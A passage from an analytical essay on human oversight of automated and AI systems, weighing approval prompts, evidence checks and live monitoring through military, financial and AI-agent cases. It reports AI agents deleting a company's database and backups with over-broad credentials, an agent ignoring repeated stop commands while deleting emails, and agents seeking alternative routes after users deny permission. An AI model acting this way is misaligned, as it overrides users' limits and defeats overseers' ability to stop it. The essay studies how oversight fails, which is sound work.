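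|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 19 | 60% | 95% |
| All testers | 13.6% | 6.4 | 23% | 86% |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 4.9 | 16% | 83% |
| Students in the cockpit | 35% | 1.9 | 1.4% | 65% |
| Participants in the overreach study | 60% | 0.7 | 1 in 9,000 | 40% |
| Anthropic's classifier | 89% | 0.12 | 1 in 4 billion | 11% |

Even a poor reviewer stops many climbs if the decisions are independent, because the reviewer gets ten chances to refuse. But the figure of one in four billion is not credible, because it depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence, which there are several reasons to doubt.

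People differ in ways that persist from one decision to the next. Anthropic's 13.6% could mean that every tester had roughly a one-in-seven chance of noticing the command, or that one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the result is consistent with both. In the cockpit experiment, each student received six wrong recommendations, and the results fall between these two extremes. 23% of the students followed all six, compared with the about 8% expected if every student had followed each one independently at the average rate.

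Differences between reviewers also raise the average number of harmful steps that pass before one is blocked. If half the officers catch 25% of harmful steps and the other half catch 2.2%, the average catch rate is still 13.6%. But officers in the first group let through an average of three harmful steps before blocking one, and those in the second let through about 44. The average across both groups is nearly 24, compared with 6.4 if every officer caught 13.6%.

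The classifier's errors repeat for a different reason. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. A request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history. If a vague instruction like this stays in force throughout an exchange, the classifier may make the same mistake at every step.

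Refusal may not end the exchange either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies permission. Each new route gives the reviewer another chance to miss something. Auto mode partly guards against this by returning to manual approval after repeated blocks. In the strait, the rival can also act again after a refusal, and the officer's software will then make a new proposal.

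Escalation could change how often people catch harmful proposals, though none of these experiments tested this. An officer who has approved jamming may find ramming a smaller step than it would have seemed an hour earlier. But a proposal to sink a boat might shock the officer into reading more carefully. If the second effect is stronger, refusals will come late, after some irreversible damage has been done.

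### Fewer prompts or better ones

A defender of approval designs could blame the constant requests rather than approval itself, and argue that an officer who had to approve only a few important acts would read each request properly.

Some evidence supports this. The testers' catch rate was higher early in a session, and Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but 3% of its requests to take individual steps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and computer files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

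But the frequency of approval requests cannot explain most of the failure among Anthropic's testers, who missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. This evidence is not conclusive, because professional testers may have already had the habit of clicking through. Still, it suggests that giving people a break would not be enough.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is also weak evidence that people would refuse a harmful one. People reject plans for many reasons, including taste, cost and a misunderstanding of what they wanted. The rate suggests that users read plans, but nobody planted dangerous plans to test how often users would catch them. Plan approval also has the same weakness as the order given at dusk, because the officer decides before the rival has replied.

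In the overreach experiment, one group of participants wrote rules in advance for what the agent could do, so that only some actions led to a prompt. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for participants who reviewed every action. The rules had already filtered what they saw, so the difference doesn't prove that fewer prompts made them careless. But in a check on the first participants recruited, the group with rules also blocked 25 percentage points less overreach in total, so having fewer prompts did not make up for what the rules let through.

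Prompting a reviewer less often helps only if they block enough additional harmful steps to make up for those they no longer see. If a share s of harmful steps reaches the reviewer, and the reviewer blocks a share c of those, the overall catch rate is s × c. Suppose an exhausted reviewer who sees every step catches 5% of the harmful ones, while a fresh reviewer who sees fewer steps catches 17% of the harmful ones they see. The fresh reviewer does better overall only if more than about 29% of harmful steps still reach them. Selecting one proposal in ten at random would send them only about 10%, lowering the overall catch rate to 1.7%, and would also remove most of the human delay. Fewer prompts therefore improve the catch rate only if another filter is good at picking out harmful steps for review.

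The content of the prompt also matters. In 31 of the file reports, the prompt did not give users enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. Skitka's engine study suggests that people choose sensibly when they can see the contradictory evidence and how reliable it is, while the simulator study suggests that a label telling them to verify does little. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show how recoverable an action is. That would be useful in the strait, where jamming and sinking might otherwise appear as similar lines of text with the same button.

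Even a clear prompt can leave out too much of what is happening. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is about actions that are acceptable on their own but complete something the user has prohibited. Suppose the officer's orders rule out a blockade, and the software asks, one request at a time, to station a boat in each of three channels. Each request is reasonable, but approving the third closes the strait. The officer could read all three carefully and still approve a blockade.

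*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some alternatives already in use. Some systems ask for a single decision on an abstract plan. The coding agent Devin has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code. Other tools let the reviewer edit an action before approving it. A second checkpoint helps with software because the finished code can wait for review, but it doesn't help once an act has provoked a reply.

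None of these studies varied the number of prompts while holding their content constant, so whether asking less often would help remains partly open. The evidence supports asking less often only when the steps that need approval are well chosen and the prompt shows each step's consequences. It doesn't support the idea that people make poor approval decisions merely because they are tired.

### Telling a working approval from a nominal one

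Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security. An organisation that relies on approval therefore needs evidence that its reviewers would refuse a harmful act. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a way to collect it. They would place an agent in the category that requires human approval only if records show that reviewers deliberate. If the records show that reviewers consistently approve by reflex, the agent would move to a more autonomous category, even if its settings require approval. The scheme is a working draft, and they report no trial of it.

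The easiest evidence to collect is the time each approval takes. Nobody can judge a long command in one second, so a log full of one-second approvals suggests that the reviewer isn't reading long commands properly. Slow approvals are harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have been reading the prompt or away from the desk. Comparing times within the same log would be more informative. A reviewer who spends as long on opening a file as on deleting a database probably isn't distinguishing between them.

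Rejection and edit rates show whether reviewers ever use their power, but the rates also depend on the quality of the proposals. A low rejection rate could mean that the software proposes good actions or that the reviewer is inattentive. To find out which, an organisation could have a second person review a sample of approved actions without time pressure and count how many should have been refused.

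Planted test cases directly measure how often reviewers catch bad proposals. Hsu and colleagues suggest periodically inserting proposals that are materially wrong but harmless, and intercepting them before they take effect. Anthropic's study did essentially this, once per person. Testing each reviewer repeatedly would also show whether some miss nearly everything, which a single test cannot show.

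A fairly small number of tests can expose a poor reviewer. Someone with a true catch rate of 13.6% would catch five or more of ten independent planted cases less than 1% of the time. Showing that a reviewer is very good takes more tests, because even after 30 catches in a row, a miss rate of almost 10% would remain statistically plausible.

The tests might also improve reviewing, because reviewers would see bad proposals more often. But reviewers could learn to recognise the planted cases, so these need to resemble real errors and arrive at busy times as well as quiet ones. The organisation also has to count the sound proposals its reviewers refuse, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every bad proposal but leave the boats unable to defend themselves.

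## Approval when the machine supplies the evidence

In those experiments, people who approved something harmful usually had the evidence against it on the screen. Students in the simulated cockpit could read the gauges, and Anthropic's testers could read the command. A commander who approves the boarding of a ship may have no independent evidence. If a system reports that the ship is carrying weapons, any reason to believe or doubt the report may come from that same system.

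A commander who relies on the machine's evidence has the authority to refuse a proposed act but no independent grounds for refusing. Independent grounds are information about whether the act is justified that doesn't share the machine's errors. Without them, even an alert reviewer can't tell a false report from a true one if the two look the same. A commander who refuses a tenth of all proposals will then stop a tenth of those based on false reports and a tenth of the sound ones. These refusals still slow an exchange, but they block defensive steps as readily as harmful ones.

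### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a Special Operations Command analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

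Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Two sources told CNN that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of them and a third source said that military planes were in the air. A passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) says that officials "dug deeper" into the report only just before the planned operation. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts that officials halted the operation before anyone acted on the water, and that the ship continued its voyage.

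People could have stopped the sequence at several points:

| Stage | Who could have stopped it | What they could have checked | What would have remained to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot identifies the cargo | The analyst | The manifest and the intercepts | Nothing |
| AI formats the report | The analyst | The source of each claim | A draft |
| The report goes out | A supervisor, if one reviewed it | Whether AI had produced the finding | Nothing outside the office |
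| Preparations begin | Commanders | The intelligence behind the report | A false report in circulation, and some orders |
| Aircraft are up and the boarding team is getting ready (**officials stopped it here**) | Commanders | The intelligence behind the report | The same, plus aircraft to recall |
| Boarding | The boarding team | The cargo itself | A boarded ship and a dispute with China |

The boarding team would have been the first people able to look at the cargo, but only by carrying out the harmful act. Short of that, the best evidence was the intelligence the chatbot had started from. Commanders presumably had the authority to cancel throughout the preparations, but they gained grounds for doing so only when somebody re-examined that intelligence.

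In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) treats the incident as evidence that keeping a human in the loop has limits. Several people did let the false report through, but the last check worked because officials examined what the report was based on instead of rereading it.

Keating also calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst better than the commanders, who may not have known a machine was involved. The second use of AI may therefore have mattered as much as the first, because the familiar format apparently made the finding look like conventional intelligence. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident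 while knowing less about where the data came from.

Calling off the operation had few reported consequences, since aircraft can return and a boarding team can stand down. After a boarding, the US could have released the ship, but it could not have undone any deaths or made China forget the incident. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, and a boarding would have been only the first step. But if a Chinese warship had then confronted the boarding party, the next proposal to reach the commander would have described a real threat, and checking its sources would have revealed no error. A check on the evidence is therefore most useful before the first step.

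CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. A newsletter post by Brittiney V (2026), *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification*, lists the ship's name, flag and owner and the chatbot's identity among the undisclosed details. Keating notes that it is unclear exactly how the analyst used AI or how officials found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the error, but CNN's own text credits officials. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

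Without a public timeline, outsiders can't tell how narrow the escape was or how much time each stage allowed. They also can't estimate from this incident how often people catch such errors. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, and uncaught errors are less likely to become known.

### Why Petrov could doubt the warning

In September 1983, a computerised Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack to his superiors. Keating suggests that people who want a human in the loop for nuclear decisions have someone like Petrov in mind.

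Petrov explained his reasons in later interviews. The system showed only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve far more. It was also new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar operators had seen no missiles. The machine supplied the count of five, and Petrov judged it against his own idea of what an attack should look like.

Bayes' rule shows how such knowledge helps:

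odds of a false alarm after seeing the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | false alarm) / P(evidence | real attack)

Suppose an officer first thinks a false alarm and a real attack are equally likely. If half of all false alarms show only a handful of missiles, but only one real attack in fifty begins that way, the ratio is 25, so the odds become 25 to 1 in favour of a false alarm. These numbers are illustrative, and Petrov later said he had never been certain. For the commander reading about the Chinese ship, the ratio was close to 1, because a false report in the standard format looked much like a true one.

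Petrov also had a different role from the one his reputation suggests. He could neither launch Soviet missiles nor forbid a launch. His job was to judge the warning before it reached the people who could, so he could veto only the evidence. In 2024 the United States and China stated that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons, a statement Keating traces to the same idea. It keeps the final decision with humans but does not require a human to judge the warning first, as Petrov did.

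New warning systems could strengthen or weaken that position. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes how AI might compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or recognise that a sensor is faulty. Either would give an officer more reason to doubt a false alarm. Agahi also reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. If officers see only the combined assessment, they may never learn that the satellites and the radar disagree. Showing the sources separately would let them see the kind of discrepancy that helped Petrov.

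### Lavender and the value of a quick check

Reviewers of large target lists have much less time to find such discrepancies. The 20-second reviews mentioned earlier were of targets identified by Lavender, a system the Israeli military used early in the Gaza war to find suspected Hamas members. Keating cites +972's report that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. If it was wrong about 10% of the 37,000 people reportedly on its list at one point, it had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The military did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of deaths.

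Independent evidence helps a reviewer only if it can reveal the errors the machine is likely to make. According to +972's sources, the quick check of Lavender's targets served mainly to confirm that the target was a man. A reviewer could confirm this without trusting Lavender, but it did not show whether the man belonged to Hamas. The check would therefore catch a woman marked by mistake but miss almost every case in which the system had marked the wrong man.

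The Israeli military disputes this account and has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. If each examination took an hour, 200 analysts working eight hours a day would need about 23 days to get through 37,000 names. An army could do this, but only by starting the review well before the strikes or by striking more slowly.

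### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a US war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. At least 123 of the dead were children. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, targeting software built by the American company Palantir.

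The fullest public findings come from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) summarises the investigation in a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline overstates the findings, which describe several failures, most of them human.

The first fault was that US databases listed the compound as a military site, although walls and separate entrances had apparently cut the school off from the neighbouring base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, so even a program that read the main database perfectly would have identified the compound as a military site.

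Review failed as well. Building and vetting target lists had once taken staff hours, but with Maven it took minutes. The Pentagon had cut US Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. According to Σγούρδου (2026), in the HuffPost Greece article *Το φονικό «λάθος» στη Μινάμπ με τις 168 νεκρές μαθήτριες*, CNN had already reported in July that US personnel ignored warnings about old entries in the database. If so, somebody had grounds to question the target and did not act on them.

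The AI's share of the blame is the least settled. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. Some Central Command personnel had reportedly expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't. This was a malfunction only if Palantir had designed Maven to make that check. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a feature that re-reviews intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. If staff relied on Maven to catch stale or inconsistent intelligence, they and Palantir were each leaving that job to the other.

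David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have seen nothing to suggest that the site was a school. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported calls in July for the Pentagon to publish its findings, but it still had not done so in October. A Pentagon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the incident remained under investigation. The US says it never intentionally targets civilians, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Senators demand Pentagon release Iran school strike investigation findings*.

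The school was one of more than 1,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Vetting began before the strikes, so 86 seconds is not how long anyone spent on each target. Checking each of 1,000 targets for an hour would have taken Central Command's one remaining civilian-harm specialist 25 working weeks. The former team of ten would have needed two and a half weeks, and the order for an extensive assault came only in the last days of February. Even the full team would have had to start earlier or check only the riskiest sites.

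### Checking the evidence before the act

An earlier veto would probably have changed the outcome in two of these cases. If someone had checked the chatbot's answer against the ship's manifest before the report went out, no aircraft would have needed to take off because of it. The school at Minab had been visible from space for years, and because buildings don't move, analysts could have checked them in peacetime without delaying any strikes. Some of the evidence about ships and people is always new because they move, so somebody has to check it during the crisis.

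In the ladder model, this kind of veto affects speed differently from approval before each act. Suppose one side spends ten minutes checking the evidence before its first step and then lets its machine act without further approval. The climb to the tenth rung takes 620 seconds, the same as with ten one-minute approvals, but the ten minutes now come in one stretch, which gives people time to telephone a colleague or find a second source. If the evidence is false, the climb never starts. But if it is true, the exchange then rises one rung every two seconds, so the check can't replace a veto over later steps.

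In September, three senior US senators asked for something close to a veto over evidence. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they called for inspectors general to investigate both the ship incident and Minab, and for professional standards to keep AI-generated errors out of all distributed intelligence reports, especially those that might prompt action against a nuclear-armed adversary. Schuler notes that the military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. No standard will catch every error, but if reports had to name the source of each claim and disclose the use of AI, commanders would at least know what to check.

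The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software could help because it can compare thousands of records with recent images faster than any team, but how much it helps depends on the data it uses. If two checks each catch 80% of bad targets and their errors are independent, 4% get through. If both rely on the same outdated record, they miss the same targets and 20% get through, no matter how many times the software repeats the check.

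## Monitoring with the power to interrupt

Monitoring covers the later steps, which a check of the evidence before the first step does not. It does not delay each step, because the machine keeps acting until a person stops it. In the ladder model, however, the monitor needed 90 seconds to react, while two unapproved machines reached the top in 20. Whether that reaction time can be shortened depends on what a person has to do to stop a machine.

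### Five steps before a machine stops

The monitor has to notice that something is happening, understand what it is, decide whether to stop it and issue the stop, which then has to take effect. If W is the reaction window, the monitor prevents the harm only if:

notice + understand + decide + issue + take effect < W

Suppose the officer in the strait watches ten boats, looking at each in turn for four seconds. A full round takes 40 seconds, so if a boat misbehaves at a random moment, the officer sees it about 20 seconds later on average. The officer then spends 40 seconds understanding the situation, 20 deciding and 2 pressing the button, and the order takes 8 seconds to reach the boat and halt it. These illustrative times add up to the model's 90 seconds.

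An officer who takes 90 seconds on average will miss a 90-second window about half the time, because noticing takes anywhere from 0 to 40 seconds and the last four steps take another 70. If T is the length of a round, R is the time the last four steps take and W is the length of the window, the chance of stopping an act in time is (W − R)/T for windows between R and R + T. It is zero for shorter windows, and the officer can count on being in time only if the window is longer than 110 seconds.

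A better stop button would save this officer two seconds at most, but stopping before understanding would save far more. If standing orders are to halt any boat that does something unexpected and study it afterwards, the officer skips the understanding and deciding, and needs 30 seconds on average. Suppose each machine takes three seconds to reply, so the exchange escalates one rung every six seconds and reaches the top in 60. An officer who needs 90 seconds is too late, but one who needs 30 halts their own side at the fifth rung. If each machine replies in one second, both are too late. An officer who stops first also halts boats that were defending themselves properly.

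A monitor who is too slow to prevent any single act may still end an exchange early, but only if the rival also stops. In this example, nobody could stop a ramming that takes four seconds, but an officer might still prevent the sinking that would have followed.

### Losing track of automated work

Most of the 90 seconds is spent noticing and understanding, and both can take longer when a machine has been doing the work. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment on what they called the "out-of-the-loop performance problem". Participants made navigation decisions with different degrees of automated help from an expert system, a program that encodes specialists' rules, and then the system failed. Those who had used the fully automated version understood the situation less well, and participants with poorer understanding took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had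 kept more control were less affected. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the "irony of automation" that the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness fade, so the operator is least prepared when it matters most. A monitor may therefore react more slowly as a long, quiet watch goes on, and an organisation that timed its monitors on their first day would overestimate their speed.

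The best-known military example is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, destroyed a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. In the April case, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

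The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That arrangement suited a heavy missile attack, in which a slow crew might die. But Iraq fired few ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, so most of what the radars detected was friendly. The crews had a veto, but their training and the short time available made them unlikely to use it. We cannot tell from two shootdowns how often crews caught such errors, because nobody investigates a correctly cancelled engagement.

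People can also lose awareness without training or time pressure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites the death of a Tesla driver who had used the car's Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it. On the last trip, Autopilot was engaged for 37 of 41 minutes, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car then drove under a lorry crossing the highway. Hands on the wheel are only a rough measure of attention, but a driver whose hands are elsewhere also needs longer to intervene.

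### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Monitors can also fail when they have plenty of time. On 1 August 2012, a fault at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, flooded the stock market with unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had installed new code on the router, the system that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges, but had missed one of eight servers. On that server, incoming orders activated an old, defective function that could not detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. *SEC Charges Hedge Fund With Violations of Market Access Rule*, a trade-press account of the regulator's findings, reports that the router sent more than 4 million orders in the first 45 minutes of trading while trying to fill 212. Knight (a broker, despite the headline) traded over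 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million.

That is about 1,500 orders a second. If the loss had built up evenly, each minute would have cost about $10 million, although the final loss also depended on what Knight paid to get rid of the shares.

The first warnings were 97 automated emails that an internal system sent to a group of staff before the market opened. The emails mentioned the router and identified an error. According to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary for law students, Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody reviewed them before trading began. The reaction window was widest then, because an engineer who acted on one of the emails could have fixed the server before it sent any bad orders.

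People did notice the problem once trading started, but Knight went on sending orders while its technology staff tried to identify the fault. The SEC found that the firm had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, so they worked on the problem in the live market. At one point they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

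Knight's staff were therefore delayed by trying to understand the problem, and because they misunderstood it, their attempt to stop the bad orders created a new source of them. They could have disconnected the router without a diagnosis, but that would also have cut off legitimate customers, which probably seemed a large drawback before anyone knew how much the firm was losing. The firm had a risk-monitoring tool, but as Quimbee explains, Knight had not linked it to order entry, so exceeding the firm's capital limits did not stop the orders. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* concludes that brokers need controls that halt a malfunctioning system whether or not a person has noticed the problem.

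Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, and the SEC (2013) also faulted it for not adequately reviewing whether its controls worked. The episode is evidence more about interruption than about escalation, because the damage grew through repetition of the same mistake, not through a rival escalating in response to Knight's orders. If an opponent had responded to each order, the staff would have had to understand more in less time.

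### Watching AI agents at work

Some AI agents are now designed to have a person monitor them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "watch mode" in OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, that requires the user to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email. Researchers have begun to test how well people do this, but the studies so far focus more on whether people find errors than on how fast they stop them.

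Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, ran a similar test on websites with "dark patterns", designs that trick people into choices such as sharing data or buying extras. Some participants did the tasks themselves, while others supervised an agent they could override at any moment. According to the paper's text, supervision improved avoidance in 14 of 16 tasks, but its table shows improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. The largest gain was on harmful default settings, which 80% of supervisors avoided, compared with 33% of people working alone. Supervisors did worse on forced registration, which 25% of them avoided, compared with 40% of people working alone.

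Supervisors did better partly because they often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, so they could avoid a trick without recognising it. This is the stop-first strategy from the strait. It suits shopping because abandoning a purchase does little harm, but abandoning the defence of a ship may do more harm.

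Supervision also narrowed participants' attention to the item the agent had chosen, and they overlooked the rest of the page. When asked whether they had noticed a dark pattern, supervisors answered "no" somewhat more often than people working alone (66% of responses compared with 59%). Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, which were shown side by side, and often missing actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. An opponent might exploit this narrowed attention by drawing the agent's focus, and so the monitor's, to the wrong boat.

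Microsoft researchers and a colleague at the University of Washington studied a similar agent, Magentic-UI, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). In their first experiment, 12 employees of a technology firm ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent guessed the youth price because it could not find it, and only three of those participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Two participants realised this, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

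A later experiment had 12 new participants check finished runs, so it tested review rather than live interruption. A redesigned display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the evidence. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 73% to 77%. With the new display, participants correctly identified wrong answers faster, in an average of 230 seconds rather than 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 rather than 3.6.

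The sample was small and the participants had a soft limit of five minutes, so the times are rough. They also come from puzzles about prices and opening hours, where nothing was at stake. Still, they suggest that noticing and understanding a subtle error can take about four minutes, even when a person has been told to look for one. An obvious error, such as a boat turning towards a ferry, should take far less time.

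*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) examined where people's checking goes wrong. In the study, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied tests, and in two it contained a defect that the tests did not catch. One of these last two programs ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. The instructions warned participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

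Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had not been idle:

| How far participants got | Tasks with a silent defect (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
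| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two in different ways. Most failures happened before anyone had seen evidence of the defect. People reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. In five tasks, they produced the evidence but misread it. An observer counting clicks or tests would have rated many of these people as attentive, so activity is a poor measure of how well someone monitors.

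Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. Five more minutes matter little when a program can wait, but in the ladder model, an exchange in which one side needs approval climbs nearly five rungs in that time.

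Dissanayake and colleagues planted all the defects, and detection varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% figure is specific to these tasks. Participants also reviewed the code after the agent had written it, when nothing irreversible was happening. A monitor in a live exchange would have the same difficulty recognising a plausible error and less time to do it.

### Stops that came too late or did not work

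Records of real incidents provide more information about the last steps of an interruption. Wang and colleagues built their collection from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for agent products, tags and words in titles, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They checked each candidate against its news sources and kept the 695 in which a deployed agent caused a failure in its dealings with people. They sorted the failures into 12 kinds, several of which could apply to one incident. They also recorded whether the user took part in each of the agent's contributions (low autonomy) or the agent took the lead (high autonomy).

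In 60 incidents, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect. Of these, 54 were among the 242 high-autonomy incidents and only 6 among the 453 low-autonomy ones. In the starkest case, a coding agent working on a routine task for a company called PocketOS found an access token with broader permissions than the task needed. It then deleted the company's live database and every volume-level backup in about nine seconds. A person who needed four minutes to find an error would have taken more than 25 times as long as the deletion. In another case, an agent at a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records, and the system logged the export only after the data had left.

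*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that an agent that asks for approval after an irreversible act is only notifying the user, who no longer has any control. A stop button that appears too late to stop the action has the same defect.

In another 42 incidents, someone recognised the problem and tried to stop the agent or hand over to a person, but did not regain control. Wang and colleagues classified 25 of these as low autonomy and 17 as high autonomy. The low-autonomy incidents were often conversations, such as those in which the companion chatbot Replika continued its sexual advances after users rejected them. In one high-autonomy incident, an alignment director at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent start to delete the emails in her inbox. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program,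 it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

She had noticed, understood, decided and issued the stop, and only the last step failed. Wang and colleagues observe that people often regained control by acting outside the channel they used to direct the agent. They argue that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions. A stop that ends the program or cuts its access does not depend on how the agent interprets it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) likewise lists interrupting, pausing and taking over among the controls that designers should build in explicitly. For the officer in the strait, the button should cut power to the jammer rather than message the software to stop jamming.

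Stopping the software may not cancel the orders it has already given. At an Australian telecommunications company, a fault-management program kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to halt it, and each technician already on the road had to be recalled separately. In an exchange between two fleets, the software might already have sent boats, and the rival would still see them coming after the officer had pressed stop.

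The counts cannot show how often monitoring fails. Incident databases leave out cases where a monitor stopped the system in time and nothing newsworthy happened. They also favour severe cases, consumer products and English-language news. The high-autonomy incidents come mostly from later years, when agents could do more. Wang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about frequency.

Their coding also cannot separate monitoring from approval. "High autonomy" covers both an agent whose user approves its plan and one whose user watches it work or reads a summary afterwards. The 54 incidents therefore support the narrower conclusion that fast, uninterrupted action can leave a person who sees the problem with no time to use their veto.

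### Whether monitors save their attention

Supporters of monitoring can reply that constant approval wastes attention, and that people freed from hundreds of harmless prompts could watch for the few moments that matter. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, in which experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer individual actions than new users but interrupted more often. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring and argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters.

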